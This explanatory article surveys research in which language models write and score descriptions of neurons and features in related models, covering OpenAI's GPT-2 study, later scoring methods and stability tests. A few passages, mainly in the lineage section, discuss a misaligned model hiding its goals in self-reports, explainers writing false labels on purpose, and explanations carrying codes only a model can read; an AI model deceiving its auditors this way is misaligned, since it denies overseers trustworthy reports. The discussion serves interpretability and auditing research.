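# Language models that explain the internals of their own model family

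## What is explained, by which model, and how closely the two are related

Language models such as GPT-4 and Claude are neural networks. Their developers choose the training procedure but not the computations it produces, and nobody can read those computations directly from the finished model. Interpretability research tries to work out what they are. Since 2023, researchers in this field have increasingly used language models to write the descriptions. One model, the explainer, receives data about the internals of another, the target, and describes in ordinary English what some part of the target responds to or what some internal state contains. The two models are often closely related. The explainer may be a later model from the same company, a retrained version of the target, or a copy of it.

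### The parts that need explaining

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that the company Anthropic released in October 2024, continues with "Austin". On the way to that answer the model keeps a list of numbers for every token and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention component, which moves information between tokens (so that the position of "is" can draw on "Dallas"), and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which works on each position separately. Both components add their results to the list instead of overwriting it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, its value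 after layer $\ell$ is, slightly simplified,

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right),$$

where $h_0$ is the list that stands for the input token and each term is what one component has added. The numbers that a model computes in this way for a particular text are its activations. They change with every prompt, whereas the model's weights stay as training left them.

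A neuron is a single unit of the network, with one activation value at each token. Many neurons respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts have to share neurons. Barez and colleagues treat superposition as a hypothesis, because neurons with mixed meanings can also arise when a model has enough dimensions for all its concepts.

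Researchers have therefore turned from neurons to features. A feature is a direction in the space of activations that seems to stand for one concept, and it may run across many neurons at once. The common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network. Its encoder turns an activation $h$ into a much longer list $z$ in which nearly every entry is zero, and its decoder $D$ rebuilds $h$ from that list. Training in the standard version minimises

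$$\|h - D(z)\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1 .$$

The left-hand term penalises a poor reconstruction, the right-hand term penalises switching on many features, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses a public set of SAEs with about 131,000 features per layer for its experiments on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. An SAE does not provide labels for its features, so someone has to look at the texts on which a feature is active and write one.

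Features that act on one another form a circuit, which carries out an identifiable computation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced one for the Dallas prompt. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote the answer "Austin". To test this, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". Their method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

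### Why models write the explanations, and who does what

Language models have too many features for people to label by hand. Lindsey and colleagues decomposed Claude 3.5 Haiku into 30 million features, using a relative of the SAE. At one minute per feature, a person would need 500,000 hours to label them, or about 250 working years. OpenAI gave the same reason for automating the work, saying that manual inspection of neurons does not scale to networks with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. Its paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in the much older GPT-2.

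Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes, divides that procedure among a subject model (the target model), an explainer and a simulator. The simulator is given only the explanation and a text, and predicts how active the neuron will be at each token. The explanation scores higher the more closely these predictions match the real values. A simulator is one kind of scorer. Other studies use a judge, which picks out the texts that fit a description, or a reconstructor, which tries to rebuild the original activation from the description alone.

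A single model can fill several of these roles. GPT-4 both wrote and scored the explanations of GPT-2's neurons. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) split the describing and testing between two models. GPT-4o mini described features of Gemma, Llama and GPT-2 models and judged whether the descriptions matched the features' effects, while Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the sentences for testing what activates the features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) used copies of one Claude model for all three roles. A frozen copy is the target. Another copy, the verbaliser, puts an activation into words, and a shortened copy turns the words back into an activation.

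If an explainer uses a vague phrase in an odd sense and the scorer happens to read it the same way, the explanation will get a high score but still mislead a reader who takes the phrase in its normal sense. This is most likely when the explainer and scorer are the same model.

### Degrees of lineage

Lineage is the way in which two models are related. The cases fall into roughly five kinds.

| Relation of explainer to target | Example | What connects them |
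|---|---|---|
| Exact copy, at least at the start | Claude Opus 4.6 explained by a copy of itself (Fraser-Taliente and colleagues) | All weights, before further training |
| Fine-tune of the same base model | Llama-3.1-8B explained by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (Li and colleagues) | Most of their training history |
| Larger or later model from the same developer | GPT-2 explained by GPT-4 (Bills and colleagues) | The developer, and perhaps data and methods |
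| Unrelated model | Gemma-2 2B explained by GPT-4o mini (Gur-Arieh and colleagues) | No known common parent |
| Model trained on another model's text | A Claude verbaliser first trained on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5 (Fraser-Taliente and colleagues) | The text |

The categories overlap in practice. "Exact copy" describes only where an explainer starts, because nearly all explainers need training before they are useful. Li and colleagues concede that their method is not self-explanation in the strictest sense, since they alter the explainer and leave the target fixed. For the Claude verbaliser, an untrained copy of the target produced nonsense because it had never been given a middle-layer activation in place of a token. The researchers therefore first trained it on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. These were short paragraphs with bold topic headings, and the verbaliser kept that style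 through all its later training. An explainer for Opus 4.6 thus starts with that model's weights but is first trained on text from Opus 4.5.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) measured something close to the effect of descent by text alone in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They trained a "teacher" model to favour a certain animal, had it generate sequences of numbers, filtered these, and trained a "student" on them. They then compared the student's probability of naming the animal with that of control students, trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference. Among small Pythia models, when teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students ended above every control, with a median gain among those of 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order, 19% ended above every control, with a median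 gain of 0.8 points. Between Pythia and a separate family, OLMo, the figures were 14% and 2.5 points.

A trait can pass between models through text that has nothing to do with it, strongly if the models are identical and weakly if they are unrelated. The experiment covered animal preferences in small models and did not test whether mistakes in describing activations spread the same way. Still, the result is a reason not to treat two models as independent merely because they share no weights.

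### Plausible, predictive and faithful explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's real reasoning. For neurons and features, a third standard between these two is useful. An explanation is predictive if it lets someone forecast when the neuron or feature will be active.

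*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron that is active only on "2000" but that an explainer labels "the years 2000 and 2001". The label is wrong about "2001", but it is plausible, since one might expect to find a neuron for dates, and it will tend to score very well. OpenAI's procedure tested an explanation on ten texts, five on which the neuron had been most active and five drawn at random. The top five all contain "2000". If a share $p$ of all texts contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the random five does is $1-(1-p)^5$, or about $5p$ when $p$ is small. With one such text in a thousand, the mistake would show up in about one test in 200. But if the test used equal numbers of texts with "2000" and "2001", half of the activations that the label predicts would not appear.

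Even if the label is corrected to "the year 2000" and predicts the neuron perfectly, the model may not use the neuron when it reasons about years. Huang and colleagues test this by changing the neuron's value. The model completes "The year after 2000 is" with "2001". They run the prompt again, but set the neuron to the value it takes on a different prompt, such as one with "college" in place of the year. If the model relies on the neuron for the year, its answer should change. If it still answers "2001", the information is present in the neuron but the model is not relying on it there, and an explanation that gives the neuron a part in the calculation is unfaithful, however well it predicts the neuron. This test is a form of activation patching, which replaces one internal activation with another to see how the output changes.

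Even an accurate explanation with a high predictive score may not show anything about what a model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models and on versions of the same models with randomised weights, which had learned nothing. One unrelated Llama model wrote and scored the explanations. In many settings, particularly with the larger networks, the scores were similar. The features of the randomised networks were mostly tied to one token or a few. A label such as "the word *blue*" is easy to write and confirm, and was probably accurate.

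A label can also be faithful to what activates a feature, to what the feature then does, or to both. Gur-Arieh and colleagues examined one feature that was active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance. When they amplified it, the model produced words related to war. The feature seems to promote the idea of war in commercial or social settings, as in "trade war" or "bidding war", which a label based only on its activations or only on its effects would miss. Across their experiments, labels based on activating texts were generally better at identifying what triggers a feature, and labels based on the model's output were better at capturing its effects, often by wide margins.

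No test shows conclusively whether an explanation is faithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers use proxies, which rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of the process. The strength of a claim that an explanation is faithful therefore depends on the test used to support it.

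### What makes a check independent

A check is independent of the explainer to the extent that the explainer's own mistakes cannot help an explanation pass. Asking the explainer the same question in different words is therefore a weak check. Barez and colleagues recommend it as one test of a model's reports about itself, and it does expose unstable answers, but it misses mistakes the model makes every time. Having a different model score the explanation is better, and using one from another family is better still.

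The strongest evidence comes from the target itself or from records that no model wrote. This includes new measurements of a neuron's activity, though someone has to choose the texts used to take them. Huang and colleagues used GPT-3.5, a relative of the explainer, to write test phrases for GPT-4's explanations. They checked the results by hand and found over 95% of the sentences valid. The activations they compared with the explanations came from GPT-2 XL.

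Interventions need similar care. Lindsey and colleagues finalized their feature labels before measuring the effects of suppressing the features, so the results could not influence the labels. They also warn that their technique guarantees some of the internal effects it appears to confirm, so they rely mainly on changes in the model's output.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account of the Claude verbaliser, describes an explanation that quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" from a text that did not contain it. This is confabulation, a specific claim that is false but reads as if observed. Anyone can catch this error by checking the text, but a false claim about the model's reasoning is much harder to catch because there is no transcript of that reasoning. One way round this is to build a model organism, a model trained to have a known fault, and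 see whether the explanations help an investigator find it.

### What closeness may give and what it may cost

Li and colleagues insert the target's activation directly into the explainer, where a token would normally go. This method should favor explainers related to the target, because a copy of the target already uses the activation's coordinate system, while an explainer whose activations have a different number of dimensions must first learn a translation. According to Barez and colleagues, starting from a copy usually works better than starting from another model, although some studies have found no such advantage.

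The same closeness may be a weakness. If the target treats two different concepts as one, a copy of it quite possibly does too, and will give both the same description. Barez and colleagues also warn that a misaligned model, meaning one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, might deliberately conceal those goals when it reports on itself. They conclude that a model's own report cannot establish that it has no hidden objectives, which is what auditors most want to establish. A copy of a misaligned model could have inherited both its goals and its reason to hide them.

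How much each of these matters is an empirical question, and some cases from 2023 to 2026 provide more evidence than others. Judging each case requires knowing whether a more closely related explainer described the target more accurately, and whether the check would have caught a mistake that both models make.

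## GPT-4 explains the neurons of GPT-2

In May 2023 OpenAI published what was then the largest attempt to have one language model explain another. Bills and colleagues used GPT-4, then the company's newest model, to label every neuron in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Both models are long out of date and explainers have improved a great deal since, but researchers still use versions of the procedure to label and score features. The study also revealed several ways such a score can mislead.

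### From activations to a score

GPT-2 XL has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each. Bills and colleagues ran it on tens of thousands of text excerpts, each 64 tokens long, and recorded every neuron's activation at every token. For each neuron, they gave GPT-4 the text of the five excerpts on which it was most active, with the activation written beside each token. The prompt also contained instructions and a few finished examples. GPT-4 then wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) reproduces the description of a neuron in the fifth layer. GPT-4 described the neuron as responding to citations, and it was active on "(Testament of Moses 1:16–17)".

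Pichat, Campoli and colleagues recount in *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024) that using more than five excerpts hardly raised the scores, and that adding excerpts with weaker activations lowered them.

GPT-4 then acted as the simulator and predicted the neuron's value at each token on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the real values,

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(s_i-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2 \;\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}},$$

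where $a_i$ is the real activation at token $i$, $s_i$ is the simulated one, and the bars mark averages. A score of 1 means that the two rise and fall in exact proportion. A score of 0 means that there is no such relation.

For example, the real values on a five-token text might be 0, 0, 8, 2, 0 and the simulated values 0, 1, 9, 0, 0. Both lists average 2.

| Token | Real | Simulated | Real minus average | Simulated minus average | Product |
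|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | −2 | −1 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 42 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 4 |

The products add up to 52. The squared differences add up to 48 for the real values and 62 for the simulated ones, so the score is $52/\sqrt{48 \times 62}$, or about 0.95. The simulator wrongly predicted a response at token 2 and missed the one at token 4. But it got the peak right, and the peak contributes 42 of the 52. A simulator that predicted only the weak response at token 4, with values 0, 0, 0, 2, 0, would score 0. The score therefore mostly measures whether a description identifies the tokens on which the neuron is most active.

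### How a label that is too broad can pass

The choice of test texts matters as much as the formula. Bills and colleagues usually added five top-activating excerpts to the five random ones because a typical neuron is inactive on most text, so random excerpts alone might not activate it. But such a test rarely contains a counterexample, as with the label "the years 2000 and 2001".

A neuron might be active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", while GPT-4 describes it as responding to the word "stop". The description is scored on ten excerpts, which contain 640 tokens in total. If the neuron takes the value 10 on one "stop" in each of the five top excerpts, and the five random excerpts do not contain the word, the simulator marks five tokens, all correctly, and the description scores 1. If each random excerpt instead contains one ordinary "stop", as in "bus stop", the simulator marks ten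 tokens, half of them wrongly, but the score falls only to 0.70.

The correlation stays so high because, when activations are rare and all of the same size, it is close to $\sqrt{\text{precision} \times \text{recall}}$. Precision is the share of predicted activations that really occur, and recall is the share of real activations that the description predicts. Here that gives $\sqrt{0.5 \times 1} \approx 0.71$, so a description can be wrong about half of what it covers and still get a respectable score, even with the counterexamples present.

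OpenAI's researchers knew that GPT-4's explanations were too broad. Leo Gao, who found a "don't stop" neuron, was the first of them to notice this.

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) measured how much the choice of texts affects the score. They took neurons from vision and language models with their correct labels, then made each label too broad by adding randomly chosen inputs until it applied to twice as many. Any usable score should then drop. The correlation dropped for 99.9% of the neurons when inputs were sampled evenly, but for only 60% when half the inputs came from the neuron's strongest activations, to imitate OpenAI's method. They also tested how well each score separates right from wrong labels on neurons whose function is known. On a measure where 1 is perfect, the correlation reached 0.88 with even sampling and 0.66 with OpenAI's mixture.

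Correlation is a sound measure in itself, and the weakness comes from how the texts are sampled. Sampling them evenly takes a lot of compute, though, because the test needs thousands of texts to include enough activations of a neuron that is active on one text in a thousand.

### The results for all 307,200 neurons

The explanations scored 0.15 on average, and scores fell from the early layers to the later ones. OpenAI announced that over 1,000 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8, meaning that, according to GPT-4, the explanations accounted for most of each neuron's strongest activity. OpenAI added that most of these neurons were not very interesting. Huang and colleagues counted about 1,700 neurons with scores of at least 0.8 in the released data, or 0.6% of the total.

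Pichat and colleagues list a neuron for "had" in hypothetical sentences, one for "together" when it follows "get", and one that responds where a sequence breaks its pattern, as in 1, 2, 3, 5. All three depend on context, so a person skimming a list of active words could easily miss them.

Contractors also wrote explanations, which Bills and colleagues compared with GPT-4's. The human explanations scored higher but were still poor, so GPT-4's lack of skill can account for only part of the low average. The neurons themselves are presumably another cause, since a neuron that responds to several unrelated things has no accurate short description. OpenAI also suggested that some neurons may represent concepts that people have no words for.

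Scores improved slowly as explainers became more capable. They also rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanation based on the neuron's responses to them. This was an early, simple version of the experiments that later labelling agents run. Networks trained with a different activation function, the rule that turns a neuron's input into its output, were also easier to explain. Larger target models got much worse scores. This was discouraging in 2023, because explainers were improving slowly while the models that most needed explaining were growing.

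In one experiment, the researchers searched for directions in layer 10's activations that GPT-4 could explain well, instead of explaining the layer's individual neurons. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 explain it and simulate its activations, adjusted the direction to fit the simulation better, and repeated. According to Bau Lab, the directions they found scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The layer evidently contains directions that are far easier to describe than its neurons, which is also the idea behind sparse autoencoders. But the researchers searched for high scores, and GPT-4 both wrote the explanations and simulated the activations, so some of the gain may come from directions that suit GPT-4's way of simulating.

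All these figures measure prediction. To see whether a description captures what the neuron contributes to GPT-2's output, Bills and colleagues ran GPT-2 with the neuron's real activations replaced by the simulated ones, and measured how far its next-token predictions moved. For comparison they fixed the neuron at its average value. The resulting ablation score is

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\text{AvgJSD}\big(m(x, n=s(x)) \,\|\, m(x)\big)\right]}{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\text{AvgJSD}\big(m(x, n=\mu) \,\|\, m(x)\big)\right]},$$

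where $m(x)$ stands for the model's predictions on text $x$, $n$ for the neuron, $s(x)$ for the simulated activations and $\mu$ for the average. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ. If fixing the neuron at its average shifts the predictions by 0.020 and using the simulated values shifts them by 0.005, the score is $1 - 0.005/0.020 = 0.75$.

The ablation test took a lot of compute, so Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable proxy. The ablation score is a ratio of two shifts in the output, and both are tiny if the neuron hardly affects the output. A high score therefore shows that the simulated values are a good substitute for the real ones, but not that the neuron matters.

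### A distant relative that scores its own work

The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* calls GPT-2 the older predecessor of GPT-4, but the two share little more than a developer and the same general kind of design. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 1.75 trillion parameters, more than a thousand times as many as GPT-2 XL, so it cannot be a retrained copy. GPT-4 saw GPT-2's activations only as written numbers, which any capable model can read. Llama and Claude models later explained features of GPT-2 in much the same way and did reasonably well, although the results aren't directly comparable because the units, prompts and scores were different. Nothing in the 2023 results suggests that GPT-4 had an advantage because it came from the same company as GPT-2.

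The explainer and simulator were much more closely related, since GPT-4 was both. It could not simply give itself a high score, because it had to predict GPT-2's activations, and a false description lowered the score wherever a test text exposed it. But when the test texts did not settle what a description meant, GPT-4 was interpreting its own wording. Huang and colleagues found the vague phrase "related to" in over 30% of the descriptions. The description "mentions of pizza and related food items" may or may not cover pasta, and "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" may or may not cover question marks. GPT-4 may interpret such wording the same way when writing a description and when simulating the neuron, even if a reader would interpret it differently.

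Bills and colleagues considered an extreme version of this, in which explanations contain information that GPT-4 can decode and people cannot. They had people compare explanations and found that people also preferred the ones with high scores, which makes a hidden code unlikely. Their preference is weaker evidence that the explanations are true, since someone who had seen only texts with "don't stop" might also accept "the word stop". Later experiments have directly tested the separate problem of models writing false labels on purpose.

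Self-scoring can also make explanations look worse than they are. Larger simulators did better, but even GPT-4 simulated neurons less well than people did, so a correct explanation can get a low score because the simulator failed to apply it. The average score of 0.15 depends on the neurons, the explanations and the simulator together, and separating their effects requires a test that doesn't use the simulator.

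### Huang and colleagues test the best explanations again

Huang and colleagues ran such a test later in 2023. They randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 explanations that had scored at least 0.8, a choice that favored GPT-4.

In what they call the observational mode, they read each explanation as the claim that the neuron is active on all the phrases the explanation covers and on nothing else. To test whether the neuron is active on all of these phrases, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and put each into a sentence, then measured whether the neuron was active on them. To test whether it is active on anything else, they searched a large body of text for places where the neuron was active and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the explanation covered them.

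Precision was 0.64 and recall was 0.50. About a third of the phrases that should have activated a neuron according to its explanation did not, and the explanations did not cover half of the places where a neuron was active. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, averaged 0.56, compared with zero for explanations paired with random neurons.

Some of GPT-4's labels look right beside a neuron's top excerpts but don't reliably predict its activity on other text. A neuron it labelled as responding to days of the week was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also on part of a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. A neuron labelled as responding to four-digit years responded to 1959 but not to 2003, and one labelled as responding to colours responded to violet and pink but not to magenta.

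The comparison is slightly unfair to OpenAI's method on recall. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, whereas OpenAI's correlation score depends mostly on strong activations, so some of the missed cases may be weak activations that barely affect that score. This does not explain the precision errors, because the neurons did not activate at all on a third of the phrases that GPT-4's labels covered. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute the gap between the original scores and the re-test to OpenAI's sampling.

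Across the 300 explanations in the sample, the correlation between GPT-4's score and the F1 score was −0.1. GPT-4's scores for these explanations varied little, all falling between 0.8 and 1, so the weak correlation does not show that the score is useless over its full range. But someone choosing among the top explanations would gain nothing by preferring one that scored 0.95 to one that scored 0.85.

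The intervention mode used activation patching to test whether the neurons do what their explanations describe. Huang and colleagues grouped explanations under common concepts (numbers, verbs, locations and expressions of time), which together covered about 80,000 neurons. For each concept, they chose tasks that GPT-2 XL always gets right, such as naming a capital city, changing the tense of a verb or converting miles to kilometres. They then replaced the activations of selected neurons with those from another input and counted how often the model produced the other input's answer.

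The researchers selected neurons by GPT-4's explanation scores for the concept, at random, or by how closely a neuron's activity tracked the relevant words. On most tasks, editing neurons chosen through GPT-4's explanations changed the answer about as often as editing neurons chosen at random. The one exception was numbers, where the explanations did better than random selection but much worse than selection by activity.

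Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron altered the model's answer as expected from the concept, so perhaps no label for a single neuron could have passed, whether or not GPT-4 wrote it. Swapping a whole layer did have strong effects, especially in the first layer, where the 20% of neurons whose activity best matched the concept accounted for 80% of the effect. The layer therefore contained useful neurons, but selecting neurons by GPT-4's scored explanations missed them. Selecting by activity had some advantage because it used the neurons' activations on the test inputs themselves, but that cannot explain why GPT-4's choices were hardly better than chance.

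This result also limits what OpenAI's ablation test can show. A simulation may closely reproduce a neuron's small effect on the output even if the neuron's label doesn't help researchers find where the model stores a concept.

### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation took too much compute for the millions of features that SAEs produce, because the simulator has to output a number for every token. In July 2024 the research group EleutherAI published two scores that need less compute, which it later applied at larger scale in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). Both use yes-or-no questions instead of predicted numbers.

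In detection, the scorer sees whole excerpts and picks out the ones that fit the description. For each feature, the researchers used 50 excerpts on which the feature was active, five from each tenth of its activation distribution, and 20 random excerpts on which it was inactive. They showed these to the scorer in mixed groups of five. Because the active excerpts come from the whole distribution, a description also has to fit the feature's weaker activations, which OpenAI's five top excerpts leave out.

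In fuzzing, the feature is active in every excerpt, and some of the excerpt's tokens are marked. In five cases out of seven the marked tokens are the ones that activated the feature, and in the other two they are picked at random. The scorer decides whether the marks are right. Fuzzing is meant to catch descriptions that fit the excerpt as a whole but not the tokens that activate the feature. If a feature is active only on the word "goal", the description "articles about football" may do well in detection, because the excerpts are mostly about football, but it should fail when the scorer has to tell "goal" from the words around it.

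To evaluate five examples, simulation needed a prompt of about 24,000 tokens, while detection and fuzzing each needed under 800. At the prices of the time, scoring a million features with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost about $96,000 by simulation and $2,540 by either detection or fuzzing. The average of the detection and fuzzing scores had a correlation of 0.61 with simulation scores. EleutherAI treated this as a sanity check, since it did not regard simulation scores as ground truth either.

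Neither method solves the problem of broad labels. Suppose again that a feature is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". In detection, all 50 active excerpts contain "stop" and the 20 random ones probably do not, so the label "the word stop" separates them perfectly. In fuzzing, the correct marks are on "stop" and the incorrect ones are on other words, so the same label again gets everything right. EleutherAI acknowledged that random counterexamples are a weak test of precision and that this matters more for more specific features. It also had a model write ten texts from each explanation and checked whether the feature was active on them. A significant fraction of the explanations failed to produce texts that activated their feature, but the cause could be the model's poor writing as well as a poor explanation.

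In fuzzing, the scorer, Meta's Llama-3 70B, generally labelled correct marks as correct but failed to identify incorrect ones, even though they were on random words. EleutherAI suspected that the task was too hard for it. A feature can therefore score poorly at fuzzing because of the scorer, just as a neuron could score poorly at simulation because of GPT-4.

EleutherAI's experiments also seem to contradict one of OpenAI's findings. Bills and colleagues got better scores when they gave the explainer only the excerpts with the strongest activations. EleutherAI found that explanations based on these alone were too narrow, and that excerpts from the whole distribution gave better scores. This is likely because each team tested its explanations on texts similar to the excerpts that worked best for its explainer. OpenAI tested largely on the strongest activations, and EleutherAI tested on all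 levels. A higher score may therefore mean only that the explainer was given the kind of text used for scoring.

In most of these experiments, EleutherAI used Llama-3 70B to write the explanations. Llama is not related to GPT-2, so the explainer and target were no longer from the same model family, but the explainer still scored its own explanations.

### How far a score depends on the set-up

If a score describes a feature, it should stay much the same when a researcher changes an incidental detail of the procedure. In July 2026 van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested this on SAE features from two models, the small Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B. They changed one thing at a time: the collection of texts, the random draw of examples from it, the explainer, or the wording of the explanation. They measured the stability of each score with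 the intraclass correlation,

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}},$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variation in scores from one feature to another and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variation for the same feature when the set-up changes. A value near 1 means that the score depends almost entirely on the feature, and a value near 0 that it depends on the set-up. By the usual convention, anything below 0.5 is poor. Estimates can fall slightly below zero when there is no stable difference between features at all.

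| What changed | Simulation (Pythia / Apertus) | Detection (Pythia / Apertus) | Fuzzing (Pythia / Apertus) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

The random draw of excerpts is the most worrying factor, because researchers are least likely to report it. For each of five draws, van der Ben and colleagues took ten excerpts from a feature's top 100, had the explainer write a new explanation and scored it. Under both simulation and detection, the scores from one draw did not predict which features would score well on the next. The ten best features from one draw overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as two random selections would.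 Fuzzing scores were unreliable throughout, and changed even when only the wording of the explanation did.

Averages over many features were much more stable. On Pythia, the average detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four very different collections of texts. Claims about a whole model, such as OpenAI's finding that most explanations of GPT-2's neurons score poorly, are therefore more reliable than claims that a particular neuron has a good explanation, though auditors usually need the latter. The 2026 experiments did not cover GPT-2's neurons, and they simulated one number per text, whereas OpenAI's simulator gave one per token, so the figures do not apply directly to OpenAI's scores. But those scores were also based on a few excerpts per neuron, and there is no obvious reason to expect them to be more stable.

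Not all of the instability is measurement error. A feature that scores well on Wikipedia and badly on computer code may be about something that rarely comes up in code. That cannot explain all of it, because the ten best features on the Pile and the ten best on C4, both general collections of web text, overlapped less than expected by chance.

Researchers use these scores to compare SAE designs, but in simulation scores on Pythia, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variation and the SAE design for less than 7%. For every score and both models, the procedural choices together mattered more than the design. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating an evaluation with several draws and publishing a measure of stability with the score. Comparing the explanations doesn't show whether the scores are stable, because the explanations remained similar in meaning even when their scores differed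 widely.

The study has a gap where GPT-4's self-scoring was weakest. Google's Gemini Flash did all the scoring and was also the main explainer. In the comparison of explainers, it scored its own explanations alongside those of GPT-4o mini. The experiment cannot show whether Gemini Flash scores its own phrasing more favourably, or how much the scores would change with another scorer.

Gemini Flash also wrote the paraphrases, so the high values for wording in the simulation and detection columns show that its scores hardly change when it rewords an explanation itself. Van der Ben and colleagues point out that the test may overstate how stable the scores are, since a model may choose just those rewordings that it interprets as equivalent. They propose repeating the test with paraphrases from a structurally different model.

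## Trained labellers and agents that run experiments

GPT-4 explained GPT-2's neurons from a prompt, without any training for the task. In October 2024 the research organisation Transluce trained models for it. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) described all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta trained to follow instructions. The models are now old, but projects from 2026 still use Transluce's labels and its labelling models.

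### Choosing the best of many descriptions

Transluce used GPT-4o mini as its explainer. The model received 10 to 20 of the texts on which a neuron was most active, with the activating words in brackets, and wrote a description of the neuron. Choi and colleagues repeated this many times per neuron, changing the selection of texts and the worked example in the prompt each time. A simulator then predicted the neuron's activations from each description, and the researchers kept the description whose predictions correlated best with the actual activations.

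Candidate labels for the same neuron could score very differently. For one neuron in the last layer, a description about technical information and official documentation scored 0.01, and one about stability and reliability scored 0.08. A third, which listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB" and "CAB", scored 0.86. The activating texts were in several languages and on unrelated subjects, so a labeller looking for a common topic would have found the wrong one or none. More candidates gave better labels, but the gains shrank quickly.

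Running a large simulator on every candidate description would have taken too much compute, so Choi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as a simulator. They trained it to take a description and a text and output the neuron's real activation at each token, on a scale from 0 to 10. Ideally they would have trained it on accurate descriptions, but they did not have these yet. So they trained a first simulator on randomly chosen candidates, used it to pick the best candidates for a new set of neurons, and trained a second simulator on those.

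They improved the explainer in a similar way, by fine-tuning GPT-4o mini on the best of 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons. The published labels are the best of 25 attempts by this fine-tuned explainer, and cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron. Choi and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the labels of 8,000 neurons, and it became a slightly better explainer than the fine-tuned GPT-4o mini that had produced those labels.

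Transluce's simulator and its second explainer, a Llama model, were both retrained copies of the target. But the explainer received only text with marked words, and its shared weights gave it no direct access to the target's activations. Its small advantage also has a simpler explanation than shared weights, since it learned from descriptions that the simulator had already selected.

For a human comparison, one author labelled 100 neurons and could revise each label after seeing its score. The human labels averaged 0.55 and the automated ones 0.61. However, the simulator was trained on labels much like the automated ones and might have favoured their style. With an untuned Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as the simulator, the averages fell to 0.34 and 0.38, and the automated label scored higher for 65 neurons, down from 75. The automated labels kept their lead, but the explainer had 25 attempts per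 neuron and the human had about three.

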